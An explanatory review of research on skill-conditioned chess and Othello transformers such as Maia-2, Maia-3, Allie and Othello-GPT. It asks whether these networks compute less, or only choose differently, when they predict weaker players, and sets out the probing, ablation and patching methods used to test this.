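# Skill-conditioned chess and Othello transformers: does internal planning follow the strength of the simulated player?

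## The question and the tools used to test it

Skill-conditioned game transformers are neural networks trained on records of human games to predict the next move of a player of a given strength. Some take the player's rating as an input, while others infer the player's strength from only the moves so far. Most of the research concerns chess, with a smaller amount on the board game Othello. The best-known models are the Maia networks, a series of chess predictors that a group centred on the University of Toronto has developed since 2020. They predict the moves of both beginners and masters, including their mistakes, and researchers have begun to ask what changes inside such a network when it predicts a weak player's moves.

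Most chess players meet the following position early on. White has advanced the king's pawn and moved a bishop to c4 and the queen to h5, while Black has moved a pawn to e5 and a knight to c6. White's queen and bishop both attack the pawn at f7, which only the black king defends, and White threatens to capture it with checkmate. A beginner plays the other knight to f6. This move is tempting because it attacks the white queen, but it leaves f7 as weak as before and White mates at once. A lesson on this trap from the chess website World Chess marks the knight move with two question marks, the symbol for a blunder, or serious mistake. A master pushes a pawn to g6, which attacks the queen and blocks its path to f7.

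Suppose a network gives the knight move the highest probability when the stated rating is 800, and the pawn move the highest probability when it is 2200. Both predictions are correct. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) found that their network switched in this way in about 22% of positions, which they call transitional. In these positions, it predicted an inferior move at every rating up to some point and the best move at every rating above it. The board and the network's weights, the numbers that training fixed, are the same on both sides of the switch. The network may not register the threat of mate when the rating is low, or it may register the threat at every rating and predict the blunder anyway because that is what beginners play.

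### The predictor and the simulated player

The predictor is the trained network, which outputs a probability for each possible next move. The simulated player is the human, of a given strength, whose move the predictor has to guess. If players rated 800 mostly move the knight in a given position, a high probability on that move is an accurate prediction, even if the move is weak, and does not by itself mean the predictor is bad at chess.

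The distinction comes from writing about language models. In 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus proposed that a model trained to predict text is a simulator, separate from the characters who appear in the text it generates. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) developed the idea for chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They argue that the simulator has at least the combined capacities of all the characters it can produce, but they take no position on whether the network represents those characters internally.

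A chess network that predicts masters' moves well must be able to do the computation this requires, at least when the stated rating is high. It may not do the same computation when the stated rating is low, even if it still could.

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting someone's errors takes more insight than making them. By this argument, a weak player's moves can be hard to predict even though they take less skill to produce. His example is an actress who reproduces a person's mistakes but need not be as error-prone as that person. The argument concerns what the training task rewards, and one commenter on the essay objected, fairly, that facts about the task do not settle what kind of thing the trained network is.

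Tang and colleagues report that Maia-2's first choice matched the human move 51.7% of the time for players rated up to 1600, 54.2% for those between 1600 and 2000, and 53.9% for those above 2000. These figures do not support the idea that weak play is simple. Part of the gap is probably due to randomness. People converge on the few good moves, while their bad moves vary more, and when a slip is unforeseeable, a predictor can do no better than spread its probability over many moves. A predictor of weak players therefore has to model the patterns in their errors and also allow for noise.

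### Two accounts of weak play

The less-computation account holds that a lower rating makes the network represent less about the position or look less far ahead. In the example, the fact that queen and bishop together threaten mate would be faint or missing at a stated rating of 800, and the network would arrive at the knight move through some shallow regularity, such as beginners' fondness for attacking queens. The different-choice account holds that the network represents much the same at every rating, the mate threat included, and that only the choice of move changes. (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, test a version of this pair on Maia-2, phrased as less available knowledge against a different use of retained knowledge.)

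Research on human players gives some reason to take the less-computation account seriously. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, cites a 2023 experiment by van Opheusden and colleagues, who found that people plan further ahead as they gain expertise. A network that reproduced a beginner's way of thinking would therefore plan less when it predicted a beginner's moves. But the network is trained only to match the moves, so it could use any internal process that produces the right probabilities.

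An older result rules out the simplest form of the account, in which a weak player is just a strong player who calculates less. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, which introduced the first Maia networks, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) limited the search of Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, to 15 different depths. If shallow search resembled weak human play, the shallow versions should have matched weak players' moves best, but the stronger versions predicted human moves better at almost every skill level. A subtler form of the account remains possible, because a network trained on human games could learn to omit the particular calculations that beginners omit, rather than cut every line short at the same depth.

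The way these networks learn gives the different-choice account some support. Training penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the move the human played. If, for example, 60% of players rated 800 move the knight, 25% find the pawn move and the rest do something else, the average penalty is lowest when the network outputs exactly those proportions. Representing the threat helps the network get the 25% right and distinguish this position from one in which half of the beginners see the threat. Leaving the threat out would save no computation, because the network performs the same arithmetic whatever the rating.

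However, this argument weakens as the ideas in a position become harder. If a combination is so deep that players rated 800 never find it, it has no effect on their moves, so training does not push the network to represent it when the stated rating is 800. A mixed view is therefore quite plausible, in which the network represents simple facts at every rating, works out longer lines only when the rating is high, and also changes how it gets from what it represents to a move. Jiao and colleagues themselves allow that a different use of knowledge may not be the only mechanism.

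### Measuring players and moves

These accounts would be very hard to tell apart in ordinary language, because neither a writer's proficiency nor the knowledge relevant to a sentence has an agreed measure. Chess is more convenient, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg chose it for three reasons. Programs already play better than any human, so their own limits do not get in the way. Online sites store the exact circumstances of each decision, with more than a billion games in 2019 alone. The players range from complete amateurs to the world champion. The rules also fix a finite set of legal moves, and a researcher can present the same board to the same network twice and change only the stated rating. A rating used in this way is a skill condition. If the board were not held fixed, comparing weak and strong players would also mean comparing the different positions they get into.

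The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating. Its central assumption is that the difference between two ratings determines the expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_player) / 400))

For a player rated 400 points above the opponent, the exponent is −1 and 10⁻¹ is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and the opponent's is about 0.09. A 200-point gap gives about 0.76, consistent with Tang and colleagues' rule of thumb of roughly a 75% win rate. Ratings change more after a surprising result, so a win over a much stronger opponent earns more points than a win over a weaker one.

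The formula uses only rating differences, so ratings are comparable only among players who share a pool of opponents. Lichess, the free website whose games were used to train the Maia networks, uses Glicko-2, a later system based on Elo's. In 2020 the mean rating there was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. Litman notes that online ratings run well above those of the US Chess Federation, where a player rated 1200 is intermediate and one rated 2100 might be a local champion. A rating is also an average over many games, so it does not specify which move a player will choose in a given position, which is what the predictors have to predict.

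Engines such as Stockfish grade the moves themselves. They express the value of a position in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn, so that a move which gives away a pawn for nothing costs about 100. The same loss matters more in a level game than in one already won, and researchers therefore often convert centipawns to winning chances. Jiao and colleagues use the formula

win rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns))

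and count a move as a blunder if it costs at least ten percentage points. From a level position, where the formula gives 50%, a loss of about 110 centipawns is enough. A player who is 900 centipawns ahead, by contrast, can throw away 300 of them and lose only about six points, from 96% to 90%.

### Inside the network

A transformer is a neural network that splits its input into units called tokens, gives each token a vector (a list of numbers), and updates these vectors repeatedly while passing information between them. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the engine Leela Chess Zero, in which each of the 64 squares is a token, so f7 has its own vector. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) examines a network whose input is a written game record, with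 each character as a token. This network never receives a picture of the board.

Each round of updating is a layer, and Leela's network has 15. The Maia networks choose each move in a single pass through their layers, with no program that tries out continuations as Stockfish does. If they look ahead at all, they must do it within that fixed number of layers.

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. Jenner and colleagues found heads in Leela that attend mainly to squares a knight's move away. In the opening example, such a head could carry to f6 the information that the white queen is on h5, a knight's move away. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. For f7, it might at first record little more than a black pawn, and some layers later also record that White attacks the square twice and Black defends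 it once.

The network ends by computing a raw score, called a logit, for every move. It then converts the logits into probabilities, which together form the policy. Each move's probability is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of that quantity over all moves. If the pawn move had a logit of 3, the knight move a logit of 1, and every other move a logit low enough to ignore, the policy would give the pawn move 88% and the knight move 12%. Litman measures effects on a single move's logit because, unlike the move's probability, it does not depend on the logits of the other moves.

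### Probes, ablations and patches

To find out what a network represents, researchers often train a linear probe. This simple classifier predicts a property of the position from the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Karvonen trained one for each square of the board, with 13 possible answers (empty, or one of the six kinds of piece in either colour). Each probe multiplies an activation vector of 512 numbers by a table of learned weights and converts the 13 results to probabilities. A linear probe is too simple to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, so if it succeeds, the network must already have computed most of the board state. Karvonen's probes classified more than 99% of squares correctly on the trained networks, which should be compared with a baseline of about 75% on a network with random weights.

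A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. Suppose a probe detects the threat to f7 equally well at stated ratings of 800 and 2200. The later layers might use that information at both ratings, only at the higher one, or never, since it could be a by-product of some other calculation. A probe is trained to find anything that correlates with the threat, whether or not the choice of move depends on it. A failed probe is not conclusive either, because the network may hold the information in a form that weighted sums cannot extract. Testing whether the network uses the information requires interfering with the network and seeing whether its predictions change.

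The simplest interference is ablation, in which the researcher removes the output of one component, such as an attention head, and measures how the logit of a move changes. If the logit of the pawn move to g6 drops sharply when a head is removed, that head was helping to predict the move. Ablation does not show what the head contributed, and it can mislead when the removal puts the rest of the network in a state that never occurs in normal use.

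Activation patching is more specific. It requires two boards with a small but decisive difference. In the opening example, the second board could have White's bishop back on its starting square, f1. The queen's capture on f7 then loses the queen to the king, so there is no threat of mate, and the knight move that was a blunder becomes a good reply. The researcher runs the network on both boards, then reruns it on the original board with one activation, say the vector for f7 after the sixth layer, copied in from the altered one. If the probability of the pawn move falls sharply, the original vector carried information about the threat, and the prediction depended on it. Jenner and colleagues used boards paired in this way to look for traces of later moves in Leela.

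Both methods alter the network's computation, whereas the logit lens leaves it unchanged. The lens passes the residual stream from an intermediate layer directly to the output stage, skipping the remaining layers, to show which move the network would favour at that point. It might show the knight move ahead after three layers and the pawn move ahead after six. Litman points out that the lens detects only information that the output stage can already use. It would miss a mate threat that the network had encoded in some other form for later layers to process.

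The two accounts and the mixed view predict different results from these methods as the stated rating falls. The last row of the table concerns edits, which are deliberate changes to the network's activations or weights, and in particular edits that alter only the final step from representation to move.

| Test | Less-computation account | Different-choice account | Mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
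| Probe for a fact about the position | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays level | Level for simple facts, lower for long lines of play |
| Ablation of a component that carries the fact | Less effect on the best move, because the component's output is weaker | Perhaps less effect on the best move, but the component's output is unchanged | Some components weaken and others do not |
| Edit to the final step only | Cannot restore the best move | Restores the best move | Restores it in some positions |

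Ablation, in the middle row of the table, measures how much a component matters to a particular move. A component can matter less either because it computes less or because later layers give less weight to its output. If the effect of ablation shrinks at low ratings, researchers need to check the component's own output to tell these explanations apart. Edits can also be hard to interpret. Retraining the final step on the best moves may add chess knowledge that the network did not have, so researchers have to rule this out before concluding that the knowledge was already there.

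Probes test only for facts that someone has labeled. A program can label whether f7 is under attack from the current board, without any analysis, but a forced mate four moves away is a fact about future moves. A network could represent the attack at every rating and the mate only at high ones. If probes for facts about the current board were equally accurate at every rating, that would be evidence against the claim that a low rating makes the network represent less of the current position, but it would leave open whether the network looks less far ahead.

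## How a player's strength enters the network

The cleanest way to compare a network's predictions of weak and strong players is to change the stated rating while keeping the board and weights fixed, but only some designs allow this. Designs also differ in which layers the rating can affect. If it reaches only the last few, the earlier layers perform the same computation for a beginner as for a master, regardless of training. It also matters whether the network receives the game's earlier moves, because they contain evidence of the player's strength that may conflict with the stated rating.

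### Separate networks for each rating band

McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and two colleagues trained the original Maia of 2020 as nine separate networks, each on games at one rating level from 1100 to 1900. The networks are convolutional, so they process the board with small filters that slide across the squares instead of with attention. None takes a rating as an input, so to predict the moves of a player rated 1480, a researcher picks the 1500 network.

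Training a separate network for each rating works for prediction, but it makes comparisons inside the networks hard to interpret. Suppose a probe detects the threat to f7 more accurately in the 1900 network than in the 1100 network. The gap could arise simply because the two networks learned from different games, which contain different positions. Because the networks were trained separately, the same activation may not mean the same thing in both, so patching activations from one into the other would make little sense. Their predictions can also be inconsistent across ratings. Tang and colleagues found that, on a puzzle with a mate in one move, the 1100 network chose the mate and the 1700 network missed it.

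Johnson (2026), in *ChessMimic*, returned to separate networks, using 14 transformers of about 9 million weights each, one for each rating band from below 1000 to above 2200. Johnson trained only the 1800–1900 network from scratch, then made the other 13 by fine-tuning it (continuing its training) for one or two passes through each band's games. Because the other 13 networks all started from the same trained network, the activations of all 14 are probably easier to compare than those of the original Maia networks. But the networks still differ in their weights and in the positions they learned from.

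ChessMimic also takes the mover's rating as an input, but within most bands the rating varies by only 100 points during training. An input of 800 would be far outside the training range of the 1800–1900 network. The choice of network controls strength, and does so quite well. When Johnson ran 1,000 games between the 1200 and 2000 networks, their ratings settled about 650 points apart, compared with a nominal gap of 800.

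### Rating categories in Maia-2

Maia-2 replaced the nine networks with one. It sorts ratings into 11 categories (below 1100, nine bands of 100 points, and 2000 or above) and learns a vector of 128 numbers for each. A tower of 12 convolutional blocks first processes the current board, without earlier moves, and outputs eight maps of the board, each with one number per square. Maia-2 treats each map as a token, so a token represents a learned feature of the whole board rather than a single square. The ratings enter only after this, in two attention blocks.

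In attention, every token produces a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value passes to the first. Maia-2 adds the ratings to the queries:

Q* = Q + (e_a ⊕ e_o) W*

Here Q is the query computed from the position, e_a is the vector for the rating of the player to move, and e_o is the vector for the opponent's rating. The symbol ⊕ joins the two vectors end to end, and W* is a table of learned weights that converts the result to the size of a query. The attention step then computes

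softmax(Q* Kᵀ / √d) V

where K and V are the keys and values, d is the length of a query, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. A change of rating thus changes how much each board feature contributes. In the first attention block, the keys and values themselves are the same at every rating. In the second they can differ, because that block works on the output of the first.

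This design permits the comparison that separate networks do not, and there is no move history to contradict the stated rating. But the tower's output cannot depend on the rating. If the tower computes that White's queen and bishop threaten mate, it does so at every stated rating. The less-computation account could therefore be true of Maia-2 only in its last two blocks, which might lose the information or fail to combine it. Any evidence that Maia-2 represents the same facts at every rating is partly due to this architecture, and may not apply to networks where the rating enters earlier.

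Maia-2's categories are also coarse at the ends, so stated ratings of 800 and 1050 give it the same input, as do 2000 and 2600.

Tang and colleagues removed the attention blocks from a version of Maia-2 trained on less data and joined the rating vectors directly to the tower's output. Average move-prediction accuracy fell only from 52.7% to 51.8%. Most of that accuracy therefore does not require elaborate interaction between rating and position, although the average could hide a larger loss in difficult positions.

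### A line from weak to strong

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, describe Allie, a transformer with 355 million weights that treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats text. They considered giving each rating from 500 to 3000 a token of its own. This would have left few games for each rating, and nothing in the tokens would have marked 1500 as closer to 1505 than to 2000. Instead, Allie learns two vectors, one for a weak player and one for a strong player, and represents every rating as a mixture of them. For a rating k, the vector is

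e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, with γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

For a player rated 1500, γ is 1500/2500, or 0.6, so the vector is 60% weak and 40% strong. Allie places one such vector for each player before the first move. In this type of transformer, each token can draw on all the tokens before it, so the ratings are available at every move.

Maia-3 uses the same idea with a longer scale. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, the paper that introduced it, set

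γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

so that a rating of 1500 gives 3500/5000, or 0.7. The weak end now stands for a rating of 0 and the strong end for 5000, well beyond any human. Ratings between 600 and 2600, the range that Monroe and colleagues divided evenly when balancing the training games, use weights on the weak vector from 0.88 down to 0.48. Maia-3 has therefore had almost no practice with either end of its scale, and a stated rating of 4000 would be an extrapolation with no human games behind it.

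Maia-3 is a transformer in which each of the 64 squares is a token. It attaches both players' rating vectors, 128 numbers each, to the description of every square before the first layer. Unlike in Maia-2, every layer can therefore in principle work differently at different ratings, including any early processing that identifies attacks and defences. This makes Maia-3 a fairer test of the less-computation account than Maia-2. Researchers can also trace a change in activations to a particular square, such as f7, which is difficult with Maia-2's feature maps.

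In both Allie and Maia-3, the input changes linearly with the rating. An increase of 100 points from any starting rating covers 4% of the distance from weak to strong in Allie and 2% in Maia-3. The effect on play may be less even, because later layers can respond sharply to a small change in input. For example, a threat might start to influence the prediction at around 1400 rather than gradually across the whole range.

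### Rating tags and written instructions

A rating can also be an ordinary token in the game record. Li and Jiang (2026), in *Tracking vs. Deciding*, trained transformers on sequences that begin with the time control, a rating and the player's colour, followed by the moves. As with Allie, a researcher can change the rating token and leave everything else alone. Whether the change has any effect depends on training. Li and Jiang wanted a strong player, so they gave more weight to games by highly rated players. In one version, the highest-rated games counted about 20 times as much as the lowest. With a rating token of 2600, this network beat the same network with a token of 1200 by 27 wins to 13. In another version, the ratio was about 200 to 1, so weak players' games had almost no influence on training. This network still received the rating but didn't use it, and the same match ended 17 to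 16.

Even the 27–13 result shows weak conditioning. By the Elo formula, ignoring draws, it corresponds to a difference of about 130 points, while the tags were 1400 points apart. Researchers looking for differences inside the network between two stated ratings should first check that its play at those ratings differs about as much as that of the players it imitates.

Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, used plain English. Their system starts from a network that the Leela Chess Zero project trained to play as well as possible, and its weights stay frozen. A language model turns an instruction, such as a description of the two players and their ratings, into a set of vectors e. A second, trainable branch combines these vectors with the position and adds a correction after each of the frozen layers:

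h_n = B_n(h_{n−1} + r_{n−1})

r_n = Z_n(C_n(h_{n−1} + r_{n−1}, e))

B_n is the frozen layer, h_n its output, C_n the matching layer of the trainable branch, and r_n the correction. Z_n is a final step whose weights start at zero, so before training UniMaia plays exactly like the original engine. Another correction changes the move logits directly. UniMaia therefore produces weak play by applying learned corrections to a strong engine's computation, and researchers can measure the size of each correction.

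On 256 example positions, Siu and Istead found that the corrections were small in the first 14 layers and much larger in the last layer and at the output. This seems to fit the different-choice account, in which the engine's analysis is left mostly alone and the choice changes near the end, but the design favours that outcome because the corrections start at zero and the frozen layers already do useful work. The small corrections also add up, and by the fourteenth layer the cosine similarity between UniMaia's activations and the original engine's averaged only 0.55 (1 would mean that they point in the same direction). Similarity was higher in games between stronger players, with a correlation of about 0.4 with rating. Imitating weaker players therefore seems to take the internal state further from the engine's even before the last layer. Siu and Istead call their explanation of the pattern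 speculative, and they did not test what the corrections cause.

UniMaia's predictions change smoothly with the stated rating within the range of its training games. Well below 600, the lowest rating in those games, it partly reverts to stronger play, presumably because the frozen engine has more influence when the instruction is unfamiliar. Adding a full stop to "Open with the English Opening" can also noticeably change the predicted probabilities, so comparisons between ratings are reliable only if the instructions are identical apart from the number.

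General language models have learned from many game records, which often begin with the players' names and ratings. Siu and Istead tested how these header lines affect GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model that plays reasonable chess when asked to continue a record. With a fixed header that described every game as Magnus Carlsen, rated 2900, against Garry Kasparov, rated 2800, the model predicted 54.1% of the human moves in the games collected for testing Allie. With the real ratings and time control, and the names blanked out, it predicted 55.0%. The gain was also about one percentage point on two other sets of games.

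The effect is small for such a misleading header. Siu and Istead also kept the Carlsen–Kasparov header and added a sentence with the true ratings and time control. Accuracy was then 54.9%, almost the whole gain. The model evidently makes some use of the stated facts, but the names, ratings and time control changed together, so the effect of the ratings alone is unclear. The experiment also measured how often the model matched human moves, not how strongly it played, so it does not establish that a lower rating in the header produces weaker chess. Because OpenAI has not released the model's weights, outside researchers cannot look for the internal differences that the two accounts predict.

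### Strength inferred from the moves

The wrong header may do so little harm partly because the moves themselves reveal the players' strength. For some networks, the moves are the only source of this information. Karvonen's network, Chess-GPT, receives only the text of the game so far, and it estimates the players' skill because that helps it predict the next character. Limiting the ratings in the training games, as in the ChessFormer networks (unrelated to the architecture of Maia-3), narrows the range of players but does not indicate which of them is playing.

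If the input has no rating tag, a researcher who wants the network to predict a weaker player's moves can supply a game history with weaker moves, though these usually lead to a different position. Two games can reach the same position through different moves, but this is uncommon after the opening. The researcher could instead edit the network's internal estimate of the player's skill, after identifying where the network stores it.

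Networks that receive a rating also infer information about the player from the moves. Monroe and colleagues trained a small, 5-million-weight version of Maia-3 on the current position alone and then with the seven positions before it. Accuracy rose from 54.0% to 55.4%, with the largest gain at low ratings. Extending the history to 31 positions added nothing. In principle, the best move depends only on the current position and a few details such as castling rights, so Monroe and colleagues suggest that the history helps by providing information about the player. For example, a player who left a piece undefended three moves ago is likely to do so again.

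This complicates experiments. If the stated rating is 800 but the preceding moves are those of a master, the network receives conflicting evidence, and a small change in its activations might only mean that the moves outweighed the rating. Experiments on Maia-3 can avoid this by leaving out the move history. Monroe and colleagues randomly removed some or all of it in 5% of cases during training, so the network can handle a position without it. This isn't possible with Allie, which gets the board position only from the moves.

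### How well the conditioning works

Researchers usually test these networks by measuring how often the network's first choice matches the human's move. Zhang and colleagues assembled a test set of 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, in which each player typically has three to five minutes for the whole game. They left out the first five moves of each game, which a network can memorise, and moves made with under 30 seconds left on the clock. The table gives the accuracies that Monroe and colleagues report on this test set.

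| Network | How strength enters | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 (79 million weights) | Point on a line, attached to every square | 57.1% |
| Allie, without search | Point on a line, placed before the moves | 55.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | Header text, fixed at grandmaster level | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | One of 11 categories, in the last two blocks | 52.0% |
| Original Maia | Choice of the nearest of nine networks | 51.6% |

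ChessMimic predicted 56.2% on Johnson's reconstruction of the same test set, where the largest Maia-3 scored 57.3%.

The ranking reflects more than the quality of the rating input. Maia-2 lacks the move history that Allie and Maia-3 receive, and GPT-3.5 beat it even with a header that was wrong for nearly every game. Deliberately using a network for the wrong rating gives a better indication of how much strength matters. Tang and colleagues found that the original Maia network for 1100 predicted 51.5% of the moves of players rated up to 1600, but only 45.9% for players above 2000. The 1900 network predicted 48.5% and 53.2%, respectively. The mismatch therefore lowered accuracy by roughly three to seven percentage points, several times as much as the false header lowered GPT-3.5's.

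Larger networks improve predictions much more for strong players than for weak ones. In Johnson's tests, going from the 5-million-weight Maia-3 to the 79-million-weight version raised accuracy by 0.9 points for players below 1000 and by 2.7 points for those above 2200. Monroe and colleagues explain that weak play is unsophisticated but inconsistent, so a small network already captures most of what is predictable in it. Predicting a beginner therefore seems to need less of the network's capacity, which qualifies the idea that errors are especially demanding to predict and gives the less-computation account some indirect support. However, a large network may still use its extra capacity when the rating is low.

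A model that predicts the moves of players at a given rating may not play at their strength. Zhang and colleagues also had several versions of Allie, and the original Maia, play a total of 7,483 games against people on Lichess. One version of Allie searched through possible continuations, and searched more where a human would think for longer. Its strength differed from its opponents' by only 49 Elo points on average, across ratings from 1000 to 2600. Versions without search did substantially worse, including against opponents rated 2500. Giving the network a high rating as input thus does not guarantee that a single pass through it performs all the analysis that a player of that rating does at the board.

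The rating given to Maia-2 makes little difference to whether it finds a tactic. Johnson tested it on 74,424 tactical puzzles, each with one correct move, at a series of stated ratings. It solved 63.7% at the lowest rating and 66.1% at the highest, while ChessMimic's networks went from 52.6% to 76.5%. Johnson attributes the flat result to the limits of Maia-2's rating scale, but this can explain only part of it, because the score had already stopped rising by 1600 and Maia-2 still receives four different rating vectors between 1600 and 2000. Comparing its activations at 1600 and 2000 on such positions might show little change simply because its play changes little.

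The rating input works more as intended on ordinary positions. Tang and colleagues took random positions from Lichess games and gradually raised the stated rating. The share of Maia-2's predicted moves that were blunders and the average centipawn loss both fell smoothly at each step. Changing the mover's rating changed the top predicted move in up to 22% of positions, compared with up to 6% for the opponent's rating.

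The Maia-2 paper also measures consistency within single positions. A position is monotonic if the probability of the correct move rises at every step up the rating scale. For Maia-2, 27% of positions were monotonic, compared with only 1% for the original Maia networks. The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere on the scale disqualifies a position.

The original Maia networks also have fewer transitional positions than Maia-2 (17% against 22%). In these positions, the network's first choice switches once and permanently from an inferior move to the best one. Jiao and colleagues later built a dataset from the transitional positions in which the inferior move Maia-2 predicts is a blunder.

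On the mate-in-one puzzle that the 1700 network missed, Maia-2's first choice switched to the mating move at a stated rating of 1500, although the probability of that move rose gradually, from 22% at 1100 to 45% at 1900. The first choice changes as soon as one move's logit overtakes another's, so if the two were already close, a very small difference inside the network is enough. A transitional position therefore shows that the rating affects the choice there, but not that the network suddenly starts detecting the mate between 1400 and 1500.

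## Board tracking in Othello and chess models trained on move records

Maia-2 and Maia-3 receive the position as an input, but a network that receives only a list of moves has to work out where the pieces are. It has to place White's queen on h5 and the bishop on c4 before it can represent the threat to f7. It might do this less accurately when it predicts weak players, which would be the simplest form of the less-computation account. Much of the evidence on how such networks track a board comes from Othello, whose rules are simpler than chess's.

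Othello starts with four discs in the centre of an 8×8 board. Players take turns placing a disc so that it traps one or more enemy discs in a straight line between it and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A move that flips nothing is illegal, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. A game record lists only the squares played, such as D3 or C5, so a network that predicts legal moves reliably must infer the colours of the discs from the moves.

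### Random games and championship games

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to continue such records. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 human championship games, four fifths of the roughly 140,500 they had collected from two websites.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares in every layer. A probe with one extra layer, which can combine activations in non-linear ways, did much better. The table gives its error at the best layer of each network, and how often the network's most likely move was illegal.

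| Network | Illegal top predictions | Squares the non-linear probe got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on random games | 0.01% | 1.7% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% | 9.4% |
| Untrained | 93.29% | 25.4% |

Memorisation does not explain the low rate of illegal moves. Othello has four possible first moves, and Li and colleagues removed all games starting with one particular first move from the random training set. A network trained on the remaining games still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

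A non-linear probe can compute some of the board state itself, so its success is weaker evidence than a linear probe's that the network represents the board. Li and colleagues therefore edited the network's activations until the probe classified a chosen disc as the opposite colour. They repeated the edit in each later layer, which would otherwise restore information about the original board. For an edited board with N legal moves, they compared those moves with the network's N most likely predictions and counted the mismatches. Over 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average from 2.68 mismatches to 0.12. It worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, reducing the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The predictions therefore depended on the internal board, even when that board was unlike any in training.

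Nobody in the random games is trying to win, so the network had no plans to imitate and no reason to judge which player was ahead. It still tracked the board almost perfectly, which means that accurate board tracking is not evidence of planning. Tracking should also be accurate at every rating, because beginners' moves have to be legal too.

The championship network was trained on strategic play, but with about 180 times fewer games. Its poorer board tracking could be due to the shortage of data, or to strategic play itself, which reaches only a small share of possible positions.

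Li and colleagues found one difference between the networks that may reflect strategy. They edited each disc in turn and measured how much the probability of the network's preferred move changed. In the network trained on random games, almost the only discs that affected this probability were those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other discs affected it too, which fits with expert moves depending on the whole board. However, the edits relied on a probe that was much less accurate for the championship network, which could have blurred the result.

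### Mine, yours and empty

The earlier linear probes failed because they were trained to classify discs by colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network trained on random games instead codes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for "black", "white" and "empty". Coding discs this way is sensible because the rules are the same for both colours, so a single procedure can find legal moves for either.

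A linear code also makes editing simple. To change a disc, Nanda and colleagues added one vector to the residual stream at each layer:

x′ = x + αp

Here x is the original activation, p is the direction the probe learned for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at that square, and α sets the size of the edit. Changing a disc's colour reduced the average number of mismatches from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

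### How a transformer computes the board

Othello-GPT has to compute the board from many moves at once. It cannot update the board after each move, as an ordinary program would, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers.

In Othello, empty squares are easy to track because a square never becomes empty again once a player has used it. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer pass on information about which squares the players have used. Immediately after this step, a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy.

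The network takes longer to work out the discs' colours. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) traces one example, the board after White's move 8, through an early attention layer. The disc on d2 was already white after White's previous turn, move 6, so the layer could copy its label, "mine", unchanged. Some black discs were labelled "mine" at move 7, Black's turn, and the layer changed this to "yours". The information that move 8 had flipped the disc on c3 came from the vector for move 8 itself. A single layer thus combined information from three moves. This was one randomly chosen input, so it does not establish that the network always works this way.

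According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier research supports a two-step account, in which the network first updates its internal representation of the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found an important exception from about move 30, when the network often had all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the full board. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a cruder rule may be enough. The probes also became less accurate late in the game. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network doesn't compute the full board because it has a shortcut, or uses the shortcut because it fails to compute the full board. The network still relied at least partly on its board representation late in the game, since editing that representation changed its predictions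 as intended.

This is the kind of shortcut the less-computation account requires, since the network may represent the position less accurately where prediction doesn't need the detail. But here the level of detail varies with the stage of the game, and the data contain no weak or strong players.

The blog post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argues that the network relies on many separate rules. One commenter thought this might be close to the best the architecture allows. Such rules would help explain why linear board probes succeeded even on a single-layer Othello network in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023).

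### Chess-GPT

Karvonen suspected that the championship network had seen too few games, and tested the idea in chess, where human games are plentiful. Karvonen trained Chess-GPT on 16 million Lichess games with an average rating of 1690. An eight-layer version with 25 million weights made legal moves 99.6% of the time and scored 46% against Stockfish's weakest setting, which Karvonen puts at about 1300. A 16-layer version with 50 million weights made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64%. In a sample of 100 games, every one had diverged from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the models were not replaying stored games.

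For each square and each layer, Karvonen's probe computes

P = softmax(A W)

where A is the layer's activation vector, W the table of learned weights and P the probabilities of the 13 possible contents of the square. Chess-GPT also codes pieces as mine or yours, so Karvonen trained one set of 64 probes for White's moves and another for Black's. On 10,000 new games, the best probes classified 99.1% of squares correctly for the smaller network and 99.6% for the larger.

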